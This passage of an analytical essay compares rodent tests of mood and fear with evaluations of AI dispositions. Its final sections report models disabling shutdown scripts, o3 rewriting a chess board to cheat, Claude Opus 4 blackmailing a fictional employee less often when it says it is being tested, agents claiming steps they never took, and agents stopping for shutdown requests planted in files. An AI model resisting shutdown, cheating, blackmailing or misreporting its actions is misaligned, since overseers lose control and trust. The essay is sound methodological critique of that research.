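This was an advance on screening for catalepsy, which selected drugs by the movement problems they caused. In the first large trial, 3.3 percent of patients on ulotaront reported such problems, compared with 3.2 percent on placebo, according to *Therapeutic Potential of TAAR1 Agonists in Schizophrenia*.

That phase 2 trial also suggested the drug worked. For four weeks, 245 acutely ill patients received either placebo or 50 to 75 mg of ulotaront a day. Clinicians rated them on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which covers 30 symptoms and relies largely on an interview. Patients on ulotaront improved 7.5 points more than those on placebo, an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The US Food and Drug Administration granted the drug Breakthrough Therapy status, which speeds up development.

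Two larger phase 3 trials, DIAMOND 1 and DIAMOND 2, followed. *Trajectory of efficacy and safety across ulotaront dose levels in schizophrenia* (Hsu, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combined all three trials, with 1,144 participants in total. The table shows patients' average improvement in points.

| Trial | Length | Placebo | Ulotaront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 4 weeks | 9.7 | 17.2 (50 or 75 mg) |
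| DIAMOND 1 | 6 weeks | 19.3 | 16.9 (50 mg), 19.6 (75 mg) |
| DIAMOND 2 | 6 weeks | 14.3 | 16.4 (75 mg), 18.1 (100 mg) |

*Schizophrenia management* reports that both phase 3 trials missed their main goal, but Hsu and colleagues mark the 100 mg result in DIAMOND 2 as statistically significant. A correction for testing two doses might explain the disagreement.

The companies blamed the placebo response. In a statement quoted by Psychiatric Times (2023), Sumitomo Pharma, Sunovion's parent company, called the response in DIAMOND 1 "particularly high" and said early analyses suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic had an influence. The results in the table partly support this explanation. Patients on ulotaront improved by 16 to 20 points in all three trials, while improvement on placebo ranged from about 10 to 19. If many patients get better from being in hospital and seeing staff every day, there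 is less left for a drug to improve.

But a less favorable explanation also fits the same numbers. Patients on ulotaront may have improved mostly for the same reasons as those on placebo, and the phase 2 placebo group may have happened to improve unusually little. Before the phase 3 results, *New and emerging treatments for schizophrenia* had noted that the placebo response in phase 2 was low compared with other recent trials. The evidence for a pandemic effect is also thin. Hsu and colleagues plausibly suggest that hospital care relieved patients' isolation, but the study they cite for stronger placebo effects during the pandemic was about deaths among people with COVID-19.

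Both DIAMOND trials compared ulotaront only with placebo. Including a group on an established antipsychotic could have helped separate these explanations. If that drug had also failed to beat placebo, the trials themselves would have been the likely problem. If it had succeeded where ulotaront failed, the problem would more likely have been ulotaront.

The dose may also have been too low. *Ulotaront*, a review of the early evidence, explains that researchers chose doses partly because 50 mg strongly suppressed REM sleep in healthy men. This shows that the drug reached the brain, but not that the dose was enough to treat psychosis. When Hsu and colleagues combined the trials, the estimated benefit rose with dose, reaching 0.23 standard deviations at 100 mg (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.43). But only one group received that dose, and the estimate is still about half the phase 2 effect.

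Otsuka, which now sponsors the drug's development, is testing it again. Psych Congress' *Phase 3 Study of the Efficacy and Safety of Ulotaront* (2025) describes a six-week trial comparing 75 mg and 100 mg with placebo in about 522 patients in the United States and Japan. Patients must have responded to an antipsychotic in the past year, which should exclude people whom drugs rarely help. In early 2026, the registry entry, Otsuka's *A Trial of the Efficacy and Safety of SEP-363856*, still listed the trial as enrolling, and no results seem to have appeared since.

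With 174 patients in each group, the new trial would almost certainly detect an effect as large as the one in phase 2. It would detect an effect of 0.23 only about 57 percent of the time, even before correcting for testing two doses. Another failure would therefore be strong evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. The new trial has no group taking an established antipsychotic either.

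SmartCube's result so far is ambiguous. The system found a compound with a new mechanism that was safe enough to reach large trials, but it predicted that the compound would act like an antipsychotic in people, and two of three trials did not confirm this. As with the swim test, judging the screen would require comparing success rates for many compounds, with and without it, rather than looking at one drug.

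### What the recordings leave open

A syllable lasts less than half a second, so it is not an inner state. A depressed mouse might use dozens of syllables slightly more or less often than other mice, and MoSeq would be good at detecting this. But hunger, pain and drowsiness could also change the use of many syllables. To read a particular pattern of syllable use as low mood, researchers would need to know how often it occurs in mice that are merely hungry or tired. Floating was so hard to interpret because the same kind of evidence was missing.

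A program can sort mice into groups without help, but it can classify a group as "antidepressant-like" only if someone has labeled which mice received antidepressants. Even then, as with the old drug argument, the resemblance may come from a side effect. Like the swim test, the program could also miss a drug that worked in an entirely new way.

Several practical problems with home-cage systems come from group housing. Floor sensors cannot distinguish between cage mates, so the researchers in the nicotinamide study moved their mice into single cages for two nights of recording. That brought back some of the novelty and isolation that home-cage recording is supposed to avoid. Lewejohann and colleagues warn that living alone changes behavior profoundly. Keeping the group together creates a statistical problem instead. Cage mates wake and disturb one another, so measurements from four mice in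 one cage are not independent, and a sensor that records only the cage's total yields a single measurement for all four.

Home-cage recording also takes much longer per animal than the tests it might replace. With ten-day recordings, each instrumented cage can handle at most 36 a year, and the laboratory has to store and process the video. Needing fewer mice offsets some of this, but a small laboratory may still find it hard to give up the swim test.

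In these recordings, normal behavior means behavior that is normal for a laboratory cage. Lewejohann and colleagues question whether life in a small, standard enclosure represents the biology of the species at all. A mouse with nowhere to go and nothing to avoid has little occasion to show courage or caution, even in a long recording.

This matters most for anxiety and other responses to threat. Pryce's stressed mice stood out when they heard a tone that signaled shock, but might not have looked unusual on a quiet night in their own cage. Researchers can add a threat, as SmartCube does with its challenges, but then they are again measuring a reaction to a situation they designed.

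A compromise is to connect the home cage to other spaces and let the animals decide when to enter them. Lewejohann and colleagues describe such enclosures, some of them close to natural environments. Nobody has to pick the mouse up, and researchers can watch it make the same choice hundreds of times. A mouse that stays at home might be afraid, uninterested or asleep, and watching repeated choices would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the mouse often came to the entrance, stretched forward and retreated, and did so more when the space smelled of a predator, caution would be a better explanation than lack of interest.

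## What evidence would justify attributing an emotional state?

A mouse that keeps coming to the edge of an open space and retreating is behaving cautiously. Researchers disagree about what further evidence would justify calling it afraid, partly because they define fear differently. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* separates emotions, which are bodily reactions that prepare an animal to act, from feelings, which are mental representations of those reactions. Most researchers now accept that animals have emotions in this sense and argue mainly about feelings.

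Many papers use labels such as "anxiety-like." According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, the suffix signals that the researchers take no position on whether the animal consciously feels anything. They still have to show that the animal has an inner state at all, and calling floating in the forced swim test "depression-like" does not show this.

### One fear system or two?

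LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, argue that two sets of brain circuits respond to threats. One set, centered on the amygdala, detects danger and produces freezing, avoidance and bodily arousal, mostly without awareness. The other, mainly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, produces the conscious feeling of fear by interpreting signals from the body and the surroundings. LeDoux and Pine would reserve the word "fear" for the feeling and call freezing a defensive behavior. They consider defensive behavior poor evidence of what an animal feels, but they don't claim that animals feel nothing.

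Human studies can test whether reactions to threat indicate felt fear, because people can report their feelings. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice, their amygdala and body react, but they report no fear. Some people with damage to the visual cortex react in the same way to threats they cannot consciously see. Some people with amygdala damage can still feel fear and panic. People's reports of fear also don't correlate well with their behavior or bodily reactions.

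LeDoux and Pine think the two-system view explains why some promising drugs have failed. Drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, a stress messenger, reduce defensive behavior in animals but do very little for patients. The two-system view predicts this result, but so does the simpler idea that the rodent tests have little to do with anxiety disorders.

Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, argue that a single "central fear generator," which includes the amygdala, drives bodily, behavioral and conscious responses together. They cite S.M., a patient who lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain and never reported more than minimal fear when researchers showed her live snakes and spiders and took her through a haunted house. Patients with similar damage did panic when they inhaled carbon dioxide, but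 Fanselow and Pennington attribute panic to another region, the periaqueductal gray. Those patients also kept their bodily reactions, which they should have lost if the amygdala controlled only bodily reactions.

A single system could also explain why people react to pictures they don't notice. Suppose the generator's output runs from 0 to 10, with sweating starting at 2 and conscious fear at 5 (these numbers are invented). A picture that produced an output of 3 would make people sweat without feeling afraid. This account rules out a feeling of fear with no bodily or behavioral response. In an earlier letter, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine’s Two-System Framework for Fear*, the same critics argued that nobody has found such a case. One clear example would be strong evidence against their account, though they could always reply that the bodily response was too small to measure.

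Fanselow and Pennington also go too far in warning that the two-system view would make animal research on fear useless. LeDoux and Pine expect animal studies to help with symptoms such as avoidance and excessive arousal, and they stressed in reply to their critics that the two sets of circuits influence each other. However, LeDoux (2022) suggests in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be as old as life. If so, an animal could have that ability without feeling anything.

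In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) makes a bolder claim than Fanselow and Pennington, that all mammals feel their emotions. The evidence comes from electrical stimulation of regions deep in the brain. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes an early experiment in which stimulation made rats either attack another rat angrily or quietly bite a mouse. The rats worked to turn off the stimulation that caused the angry attack and to get more of the stimulation that caused the quiet one. The attacks alone would not have revealed this difference. People who receive comparable stimulation report corresponding feelings.

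The rats clearly preferred one kind of stimulation to the other, but it is less clear that either felt like anything to them. Panksepp argues that a skeptic would have to show that rewards and punishments usually work unconsciously in people. This shifts the burden of proof in his favor, since the skeptic needs only to doubt that they always work consciously. *Affect before diagnosis*, which applies Panksepp's ideas to psychiatry, concedes that nobody can demonstrate subjective experience in animals empirically.

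### Defining emotion by what it does

In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) define an emotion as a brain state that certain events trigger and that causes behavior, bodily changes and changes in thinking. They set aside the question of feelings and compare this to research on vision, which has learned a great deal from animals without explaining conscious sight.

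An emotional state should have four features. It varies in intensity, and stronger versions can produce different behavior, as when an octopus switches from camouflage to squirting ink because a threat is getting closer. It is positive or negative. It outlasts its cause, as in fruit flies that stay unusually active after repeated puffs of air. Unlike a simple reflex such as a knee jerk, it also carries over to other situations and affects many kinds of behavior. For example, after researchers shook honeybees, the bees responded to an ambiguous smell as if it signaled something bad.

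Anderson and Adolphs argue that behavior that looks emotional counts as evidence of an emotional state only if a central state causes it. They are answering the objection that insects might merely have reflexes that look emotional. Researchers can look for the central state by switching brain cells on and off.

A bigger problem is that hunger seems to have all four features. It varies in strength, is unpleasant, lasts, and changes how an animal responds to many things. Anderson and Adolphs mention that some researchers call it a "homeostatic emotion." Their four criteria can therefore help distinguish a state from a reflex, but a researcher who claims that a mouse is anxious or depressed must also show which state it is in. *Animal emotion* adds that the definition researchers choose affects which animals they credit with emotions.

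### Judgment bias

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavorably. *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* explains why animals might do the same. If bad things have happened recently, more may be coming, so an animal should be cautious when it can't tell what a signal means.

In 2004 Harding and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and not to press it when they heard another, to avoid 30 seconds of loud noise. The researchers then moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where on some days the cage was tilted, the bedding was damp or there was a strange rat inside. After nine days, the researchers began playing tones pitched between the two the rats had learned.

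Suppose that the food tone is 2 kHz, the noise tone is 4 kHz and the rat now hears 3 kHz. It should press if

probability of food × value of food > probability of noise × cost of noise

Suppose a rat values food at 2 and noise at −1, and pressing brings one or the other. If the rat puts the chance of food at 40 percent, it should press, because the expected gain (0.8) is greater than the expected loss (0.6). A more pessimistic rat that puts the chance at 30 percent should not press, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. But a rat that puts the chance at 40 percent and values food at only 1 should not press either (0.4 against 0.6). Refusing to press could therefore reflect low expectations or a poor appetite.

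In a comparison of only nine rats, those in unpredictable housing were slower to press for the food tone and for the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. They ate freely available food as quickly as the other rats, which makes poor appetite a less likely explanation.

Many laboratories have since used the method. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, combined 71 studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions made more optimistic judgments. The effect was small across all the signals. It was larger when the researchers counted only those on which the groups differed most, but choosing the biggest differences would make even chance results look larger.

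Drug experiments give the method mixed support. Across 20 papers, drugs that change mood in people generally shifted animals' judgments in the expected direction, but antidepressants that act on the noradrenaline system made animals more pessimistic.

Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, propose a rival explanation. They taught bumblebees that artificial flowers of one color held sugar water and those of another held only water, then gave half the bees an extra drop of strong sugar solution. As in earlier work, these bees were more willing than the others to visit flowers of an in-between color. But they also tended to make fewer visits to flowers whose color was beyond the rewarded one, farther from the unrewarded color. A generally optimistic bee should have been at least as willing as the others to try those.

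After this kind of training, animals often favor signals shifted slightly away from the bad one, an effect called peak shift. The extra sugar seems to have reduced this effect. When Strang and Muth changed the training to eliminate peak shift, the difference between the two groups disappeared. With 16 bees per group, they could have missed a modest difference, but the result is a good reason to test a wider range of signals in rats too.

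Some researchers also doubt that we can learn much about feelings from the task. *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents* points out that if honeybees can be "pessimistic," the behavior may have little to do with conscious experience. This matters to anyone using the task to study human misery, though it would not matter to Anderson and Adolphs.

### Affective bias and reward learning

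The judgment bias test measures how an animal interprets a new signal, whereas Emma Robinson's affective bias test, a digging task, measures how the animal's state changes the value of a memory. For example, a rat might find food in sawdust after an injection of a stress hormone, and equally good food in shredded paper without the injection. If the rat later prefers the paper, this suggests that the hormone made its memory of the sawdust less attractive.

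Ketamine or psilocybin given a day before the choice reversed this kind of preference in rats, but The Transmitter reports that a dose given an hour before only removed it. Memory loss might explain the removal, since a rat that had forgotten both materials would choose at random. It does not easily explain the reversal, because such a rat would have no reason to prefer the material it used to avoid. Robinson thinks the rats relearn the value of the old memory. So far, the evidence for this reversal comes from Robinson's group.

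The probabilistic reward task measures how strongly rewards influence choices. Gencturk and Unal list versions for people, rats and mice. In Diego Pizzagalli's human version, people judge whether a cartoon face has a slightly shorter or slightly longer mouth. Correct answers earn money three times as often for one mouth (the "rich" one) as for the other (the "lean" one). In a similar version for rats, the animals hear one of two tones of different lengths and press one of two levers to earn food. When healthy people or rats are unsure, they increasingly choose the answer that is rewarded more often.

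The researchers calculate this bias as:

bias = ½ × log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean wrong) ÷ (rich wrong × lean correct)]

A similar formula, with "lean wrong" and "lean correct" swapped, measures how well the animal tells the tones apart. As a hypothetical example, two rats each hear every tone 100 times.

| Rat | Rich tone correct | Lean tone correct | Bias | Ability to tell the tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
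| Responds to reward | 85 | 65 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Ignores reward | 76 | 76 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two rats hear the tones about equally well, but reward influences only the first rat's responses. Poor hearing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the second rat's low bias. Slow learning is harder to rule out, as it was in the sucrose test.

Pizzagalli's group found a weaker bias in depressed people, especially those with anhedonia. In 2013 Andre Der-Avakian and colleagues reported that a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, weakened the bias in rats, as it had in healthy people. This is better evidence of a shared process than a resemblance between floating and despair, because both species make the same kind of choice and the same drug changes it. But that process is learning from reward, and impaired reward learning is only one part of depression.

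### Measuring confidence on every trial

Adam Kepecs, Katharina Schmack and colleagues designed a task for hallucination, a symptom that seems even harder to study in a mouse. A mouse listens for a faint tone in background noise, then pokes its nose into one port if it heard the tone and another if it did not. Correct answers bring water, but only after an unpredictable delay, so how long a mouse is willing to wait shows how confident it is.

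When a mouse reports a tone that never played, it was probably guessing if it stops waiting after two seconds, but it seems to have been confident that it heard something if it waits for nine. The researchers count only the confident errors as hallucinations. According to The Transmitter, ketamine and extra dopamine signaling made these errors more common without affecting the mice's decisions overall, and the antipsychotic haloperidol prevented them.

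A drug that made mice more patient would also lengthen their waits after correct answers, so researchers can check for that within the same session, which they can't do with a maze test that yields one score per animal. "Hallucination" is still a strong word for mishearing a faint tone, since people with psychosis often hear whole voices. But Schmack's group found that people who were more prone to hallucinations made more confident errors in a similar task, which supports the comparison.

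### Faces and brain activity

If an inner state affects many things at once, it should also be visible in more than the behavior being tested. In 2020 Nejc Dolensek, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues filmed mice's faces while the animals tasted sugar or bitter quinine, received a shock to the tail or felt ill from an injection. Software identified the event from a mouse's face more than 90 percent of the time. Stronger events produced stronger expressions.

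The researchers also made mice ill after they had drunk sugar water. When these mice tasted sugar again, their expressions looked more like those they made after tasting something bitter. The taste had not changed, so the expression must have depended partly on what the sugar now meant to the mouse. Stimulating parts of the insular cortex, a region involved in taste and bodily sensation, also produced expressions. But the software learned to recognize events from the mice's faces, and the researchers supplied the emotional names, such as "disgust" for the face mice make after tasting quinine.

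Mouse faces reflect decision-making as well as emotion. In 2025 Fanny Cazettes and colleagues found that the faces of mice searching for water revealed several calculations relevant to their next decision, including some the mice were not using at the time. Researchers who see a facial change after giving a mouse a drug therefore have to consider whether the drug changed the animal's emotions or its decision-making.

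In the same year, Isaac Kauvar, Ethan Richman, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues directly compared mice with people in a study published in *Science*. They blew puffs of air at the eye, which is unpleasant but harmless, and recorded activity across the brain. The people were hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Both species showed a fast burst of activity, then a slower response that outlasted the puff.

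Ketamine shortened the slower brain response but largely spared the first burst. The patients and mice still blinked at the puffs but were less inclined to keep their eyes shut afterwards, and the patients found the puffs less unpleasant. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers could compare the brain response with what the patients reported, then look for the same response in mice. However, ketamine also disrupts attention and perception, so the slower activity may not be specific to emotion. The findings also come from one team and one mild stimulus. Fanselow and Pennington would probably welcome them, but LeDoux could still say that the mouse's lasting brain response involved no feeling.

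### What a claim needs

A claim that an animal is in a particular emotional state should meet five requirements. Each lowers the probability that researchers would have seen the same evidence if the animal were not in that state, a probability that was hard to estimate for floating.

1. Measures that work in different ways should agree. Agreement between two tests of stillness, such as the swim and tail suspension tests, adds little.
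2. The change should outlast its cause and appear in a new situation. Otherwise it may be only a response to the test.
3. Researchers should name the rival explanations, such as hunger, poor memory or sluggishness, and show that they fail.
4. Changing the supposed cause should change the behavior. In the helplessness experiments, silencing the prefrontal cortex did more to settle what the rats had learned than years of watching them fail to escape.
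5. The claim should make a prediction that could turn out wrong, unlike the shifting interpretations of diazepam in the open field.

A claim about feelings also needs a link to people who can say what they feel. *Bridging the Gap* argues that researchers who apply a human marker of emotion to animals should give evidence that it marks a corresponding state in them.

Harding's experiment meets some of these requirements. The prediction could have failed, and the researchers tested several rival explanations. The two groups did not differ in appetite, general activity, weight change or accuracy on the tones they had learned. The disturbances occurred at least two hours before or after each test, so the effect was not just an immediate reaction to a tilted cage. But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted once the housing returned to normal.

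The evidence is weakest on agreement between measures. The stressed rats drank as much sugar water as the others, and Harding and colleagues reasonably used this to argue that anhedonia did not explain the slow pressing. But the housing was meant to produce a mild depression-like state, and reduced sugar drinking is one of the usual signs of that state. The result therefore supports a change in expectations but counts against anything as broad as depression. The researchers also changed the housing rather than the expectation itself, so they could not show that low expectations caused the slow pressing.

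The rats heard no tones on the far side of the food tone, so the bumblebee explanation can't be ruled out either. Adding a 1.5 kHz tone to the invented example would test it. Rats from unpredictable housing should be more willing than other rats to press at 1.5 kHz if the housing only shifted their responses away from the noise tone, but not if it made them less hopeful about food in general.

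## What does this history imply for tests of AI dispositions?

AI researchers also stage situations and draw conclusions from the behavior they observe. They give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a fictional job and a conflict, such as a manager who plans to replace it, and record whether it deceives people, threatens them or resists shutdown. As with rodent tests, researchers disagree about what the results mean. The behavior might reflect a disposition, a stable tendency that would also appear in other situations, or it might be an artifact of one setup.

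*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with attempts to teach language to apes. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) compares it more generally with research on animal cognition, which has long had to infer hidden abilities from behavior. Neither paper discusses the swim test or other rodent tests of mood, so the comparisons with those tests below do not come from either paper.

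### The ape-language comparison

In the 1960s and 1970s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee, Washoe, to use 132 signs. Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many researchers thought apes were beginning to combine words as people do. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same from another chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every session and counted what happened. The recordings showed that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

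Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on "scheming," in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and don't specify what would count as scheming. They accept that OpenAI's model o3 was cheating in one chess study when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74 percent of games. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which might have just been bad ones.

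This history suggests a control for shutdown experiments. Suppose researchers instruct a model to recommend dessert A but also tell it that dessert B is better. If the model wavers between the two, nobody is alarmed. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down faces a similar conflict, yet researchers describe its wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown. Comparing the two cases would show how much of the behavior comes from conflicting instructions, although ignoring a shutdown order could do more harm than recommending the wrong dessert.

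Summerfield and colleagues also object to saying that AI models "understand" or are "willing" to do things. They compare a model to an actor, who can improvise a convincing gangster without any inclination to crime.

A researcher who worked on several of the criticized studies agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. But some studies only look for failures in a model that its developer has trained to behave well, and one clear failure is enough to show that the training is imperfect. The researcher also thought the actor comparison supported using ordinary words like "goal," because people mostly deal with the assistant character that a model plays by default, and that character's tendencies matter whatever lies behind it. This is a good reason to use such words, but it doesn't show that a model in a staged blackmail plot is playing the same character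 as one that answers everyday questions.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably causes a harmful effect in realistic settings. Causal evidence shows why the behavior happens, which requires changing the supposed cause and testing other explanations. They argue that researchers often have only behavioral evidence but use terms like "self-preservation" that imply causal evidence. Porsolt's group did much the same when they timed how long rats floated and called the floating despair.

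The paper also shows that the result can depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues had AI judges rescore the same answers under different settings, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also tested software meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and it often flagged harmless sarcasm or a model reciting someone else's lie on request.

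One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous, as it was when calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation. They object only to presenting uncertain findings as settled, a position that seems compatible with taking precautions.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

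The closest AI counterpart to the swim-test dispute began in 2025 with an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. A model solved a series of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions, for example by disabling the script.

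*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results for 13 models. o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. Adding the instruction reduced this to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced the figure to 2 percent.

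Many people took such results as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous and ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the results from the team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
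|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task | 100% |

The scoring was stricter than Palisade's. It counted Gemini as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown, so submitting answers early or looking at a file counted as a failure. The 7 percent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs.

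The final row is the best evidence against a survival drive. The researchers kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. A model that valued its own survival should still have resisted, but Gemini always complied, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The swim test has no comparable control. In the terms used for floating, P(resistance given no survival drive) appears high when shutdown would interrupt a task, so resistance in the original experiment is weak evidence of such a drive.

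The replacement threat is less informative because the researchers added it only to instructions that had already produced perfect compliance. After 1,000 compliant runs, the true failure rate for that prompt is probably below 0.3 percent, so a drive strong enough to override clear instructions is unlikely. But a weaker drive could have gone unnoticed. A more sensitive test would add the threat to the instructions in the second row, where compliance was 84 percent and a weaker drive could more easily lower it.

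Palisade tried something similar by telling models they would never run again. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that this made them far more likely to disobey, but *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as modest and limited to models that already resisted. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible.

The clearer instructions both gave shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep running the command. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept shutdown, so some of the earlier failures were probably attempts to comply.

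### Palisade's reply

Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted shutdown largely to finish their task, and say they never claimed an overall survival drive. In October 2025, however, Palisade listed "survival behavior" as one possible explanation. According to CleanTechnica, Palisade also argued that ambiguity in the instructions "can't be the whole explanation," because some resistance persisted after it clarified them.

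Two of Palisade's other results support this. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's message made models resist more, although models are generally supposed to give developers' instructions more weight. Harder math problems made almost no difference to resistance, which counts against the idea that models resisted because easy problems made the situation look like a trick.

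Palisade's researchers also point out that someone who tries enough prompts can probably find one that removes almost any behavior, so removing it does not explain why it occurred. This criticism is fair for the experiments with clearer instructions, but it doesn't apply to the control in which the shutdown came after the task, because that control kept the original instructions. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup, they worked less well than the prompts Google DeepMind had written, so some of the disagreement comes from wording.

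In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that it is worrying enough if a model resists shutdown just to finish a task. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model could resist shutdown in many situations without valuing survival for its own sake. The researchers replied that a goal from a prompt is much easier to control than one a model carries between situations, and that the problem is manageable if a sentence giving shutdown priority reliably works.

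The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether instructions will still control models as they become more capable. One commenter suggested training a goal into a model instead of putting it in the prompt, then testing whether the model resists shutdown to pursue that goal. The Google DeepMind researchers expected more resistance in that case.

The self-preservation reading has persisted, as the depression label did for floating. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cites Palisade's results as evidence that resistance to shutdown is not a quirk of one company's models or one team's framing, because models from several companies resisted. However, those models all faced Palisade's scenario. Testing more models can show that resistance is widespread in that scenario, but it can't rule out that the scenario causes it, just as testing more strains of mice in the same tank would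 not show why they float.

### What do newer models do?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and asked models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from an authorized person. Across three sets of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3 percent of the time. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

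The researchers also tried requests the models could not verify and requests planted in files the models read while working. A planted request could come from an attacker, so the right response was to keep working. The table shows results for four of the seven models on one set of tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
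|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Fable 5 complied with shutdown requests every time it could check the signature, and almost never obeyed a planted request. Caution about unverified messages explains this pattern better than resistance to shutdown does. But if researchers had tested only unverifiable requests, Fable 5 would have looked much more resistant to shutdown than Gemini. Caution explains Qwen's behavior less completely, because Qwen often called requests suspicious but seldom used the available check.

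Some models refused even after verifying a request. Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted finished work. This again looks more like a tendency to complete tasks than a survival drive.

Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates with a different kind of test. A simulated person presents an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) with a decision about its own future, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4 percent of episodes. In 43 percent of those episodes, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but according to the record of its actions, it never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken.

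Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in Zhang's test, 64 percent, but almost always complied with verifiable requests in Biyani's. Zhang's test counts arguing and delaying as well as blocking a shutdown, and most of its scenarios include pressures meant to encourage self-preservation. Still, a single figure for Gemini's "self-preservation" would be misleading, as one anxiety score would be for a mouse that seems bold in one maze and timid in another. The newer Gemini 4 Argon scored only 4 percent in Zhang's test, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

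Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation only by what an agent does and make no claim about intent. They also changed one pressure at a time, which gives some evidence about causes. When the threatened outcome was restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 percent. This was also the only change that reduced how often agents cited their own fate.

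This is better evidence of concern for survival than Palisade's original result. However, deletion is harder to undo, and a cautious assistant might reasonably hesitate before any irreversible step. The scoring counts handing the decision back to the human as delay, so it could record some of this caution as self-preservation. Researchers could check by asking the agent to delete something equally valuable but unrelated to itself.

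### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

A mouse in a maze may react to the experimenter's smell, but it doesn't know that it is being tested, whereas AI models sometimes write that they probably are. In a 2025 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated.

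The model may have blackmailed less often in runs where it mentioned a test because it behaves better when it expects someone to grade it. If so, such tests would underestimate misbehavior in real use. Alternatively, the model may treat blackmail as part of a story when it doesn't question the plot. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning its belief at random, so whatever led it to mention a test might also have made blackmail less likely.

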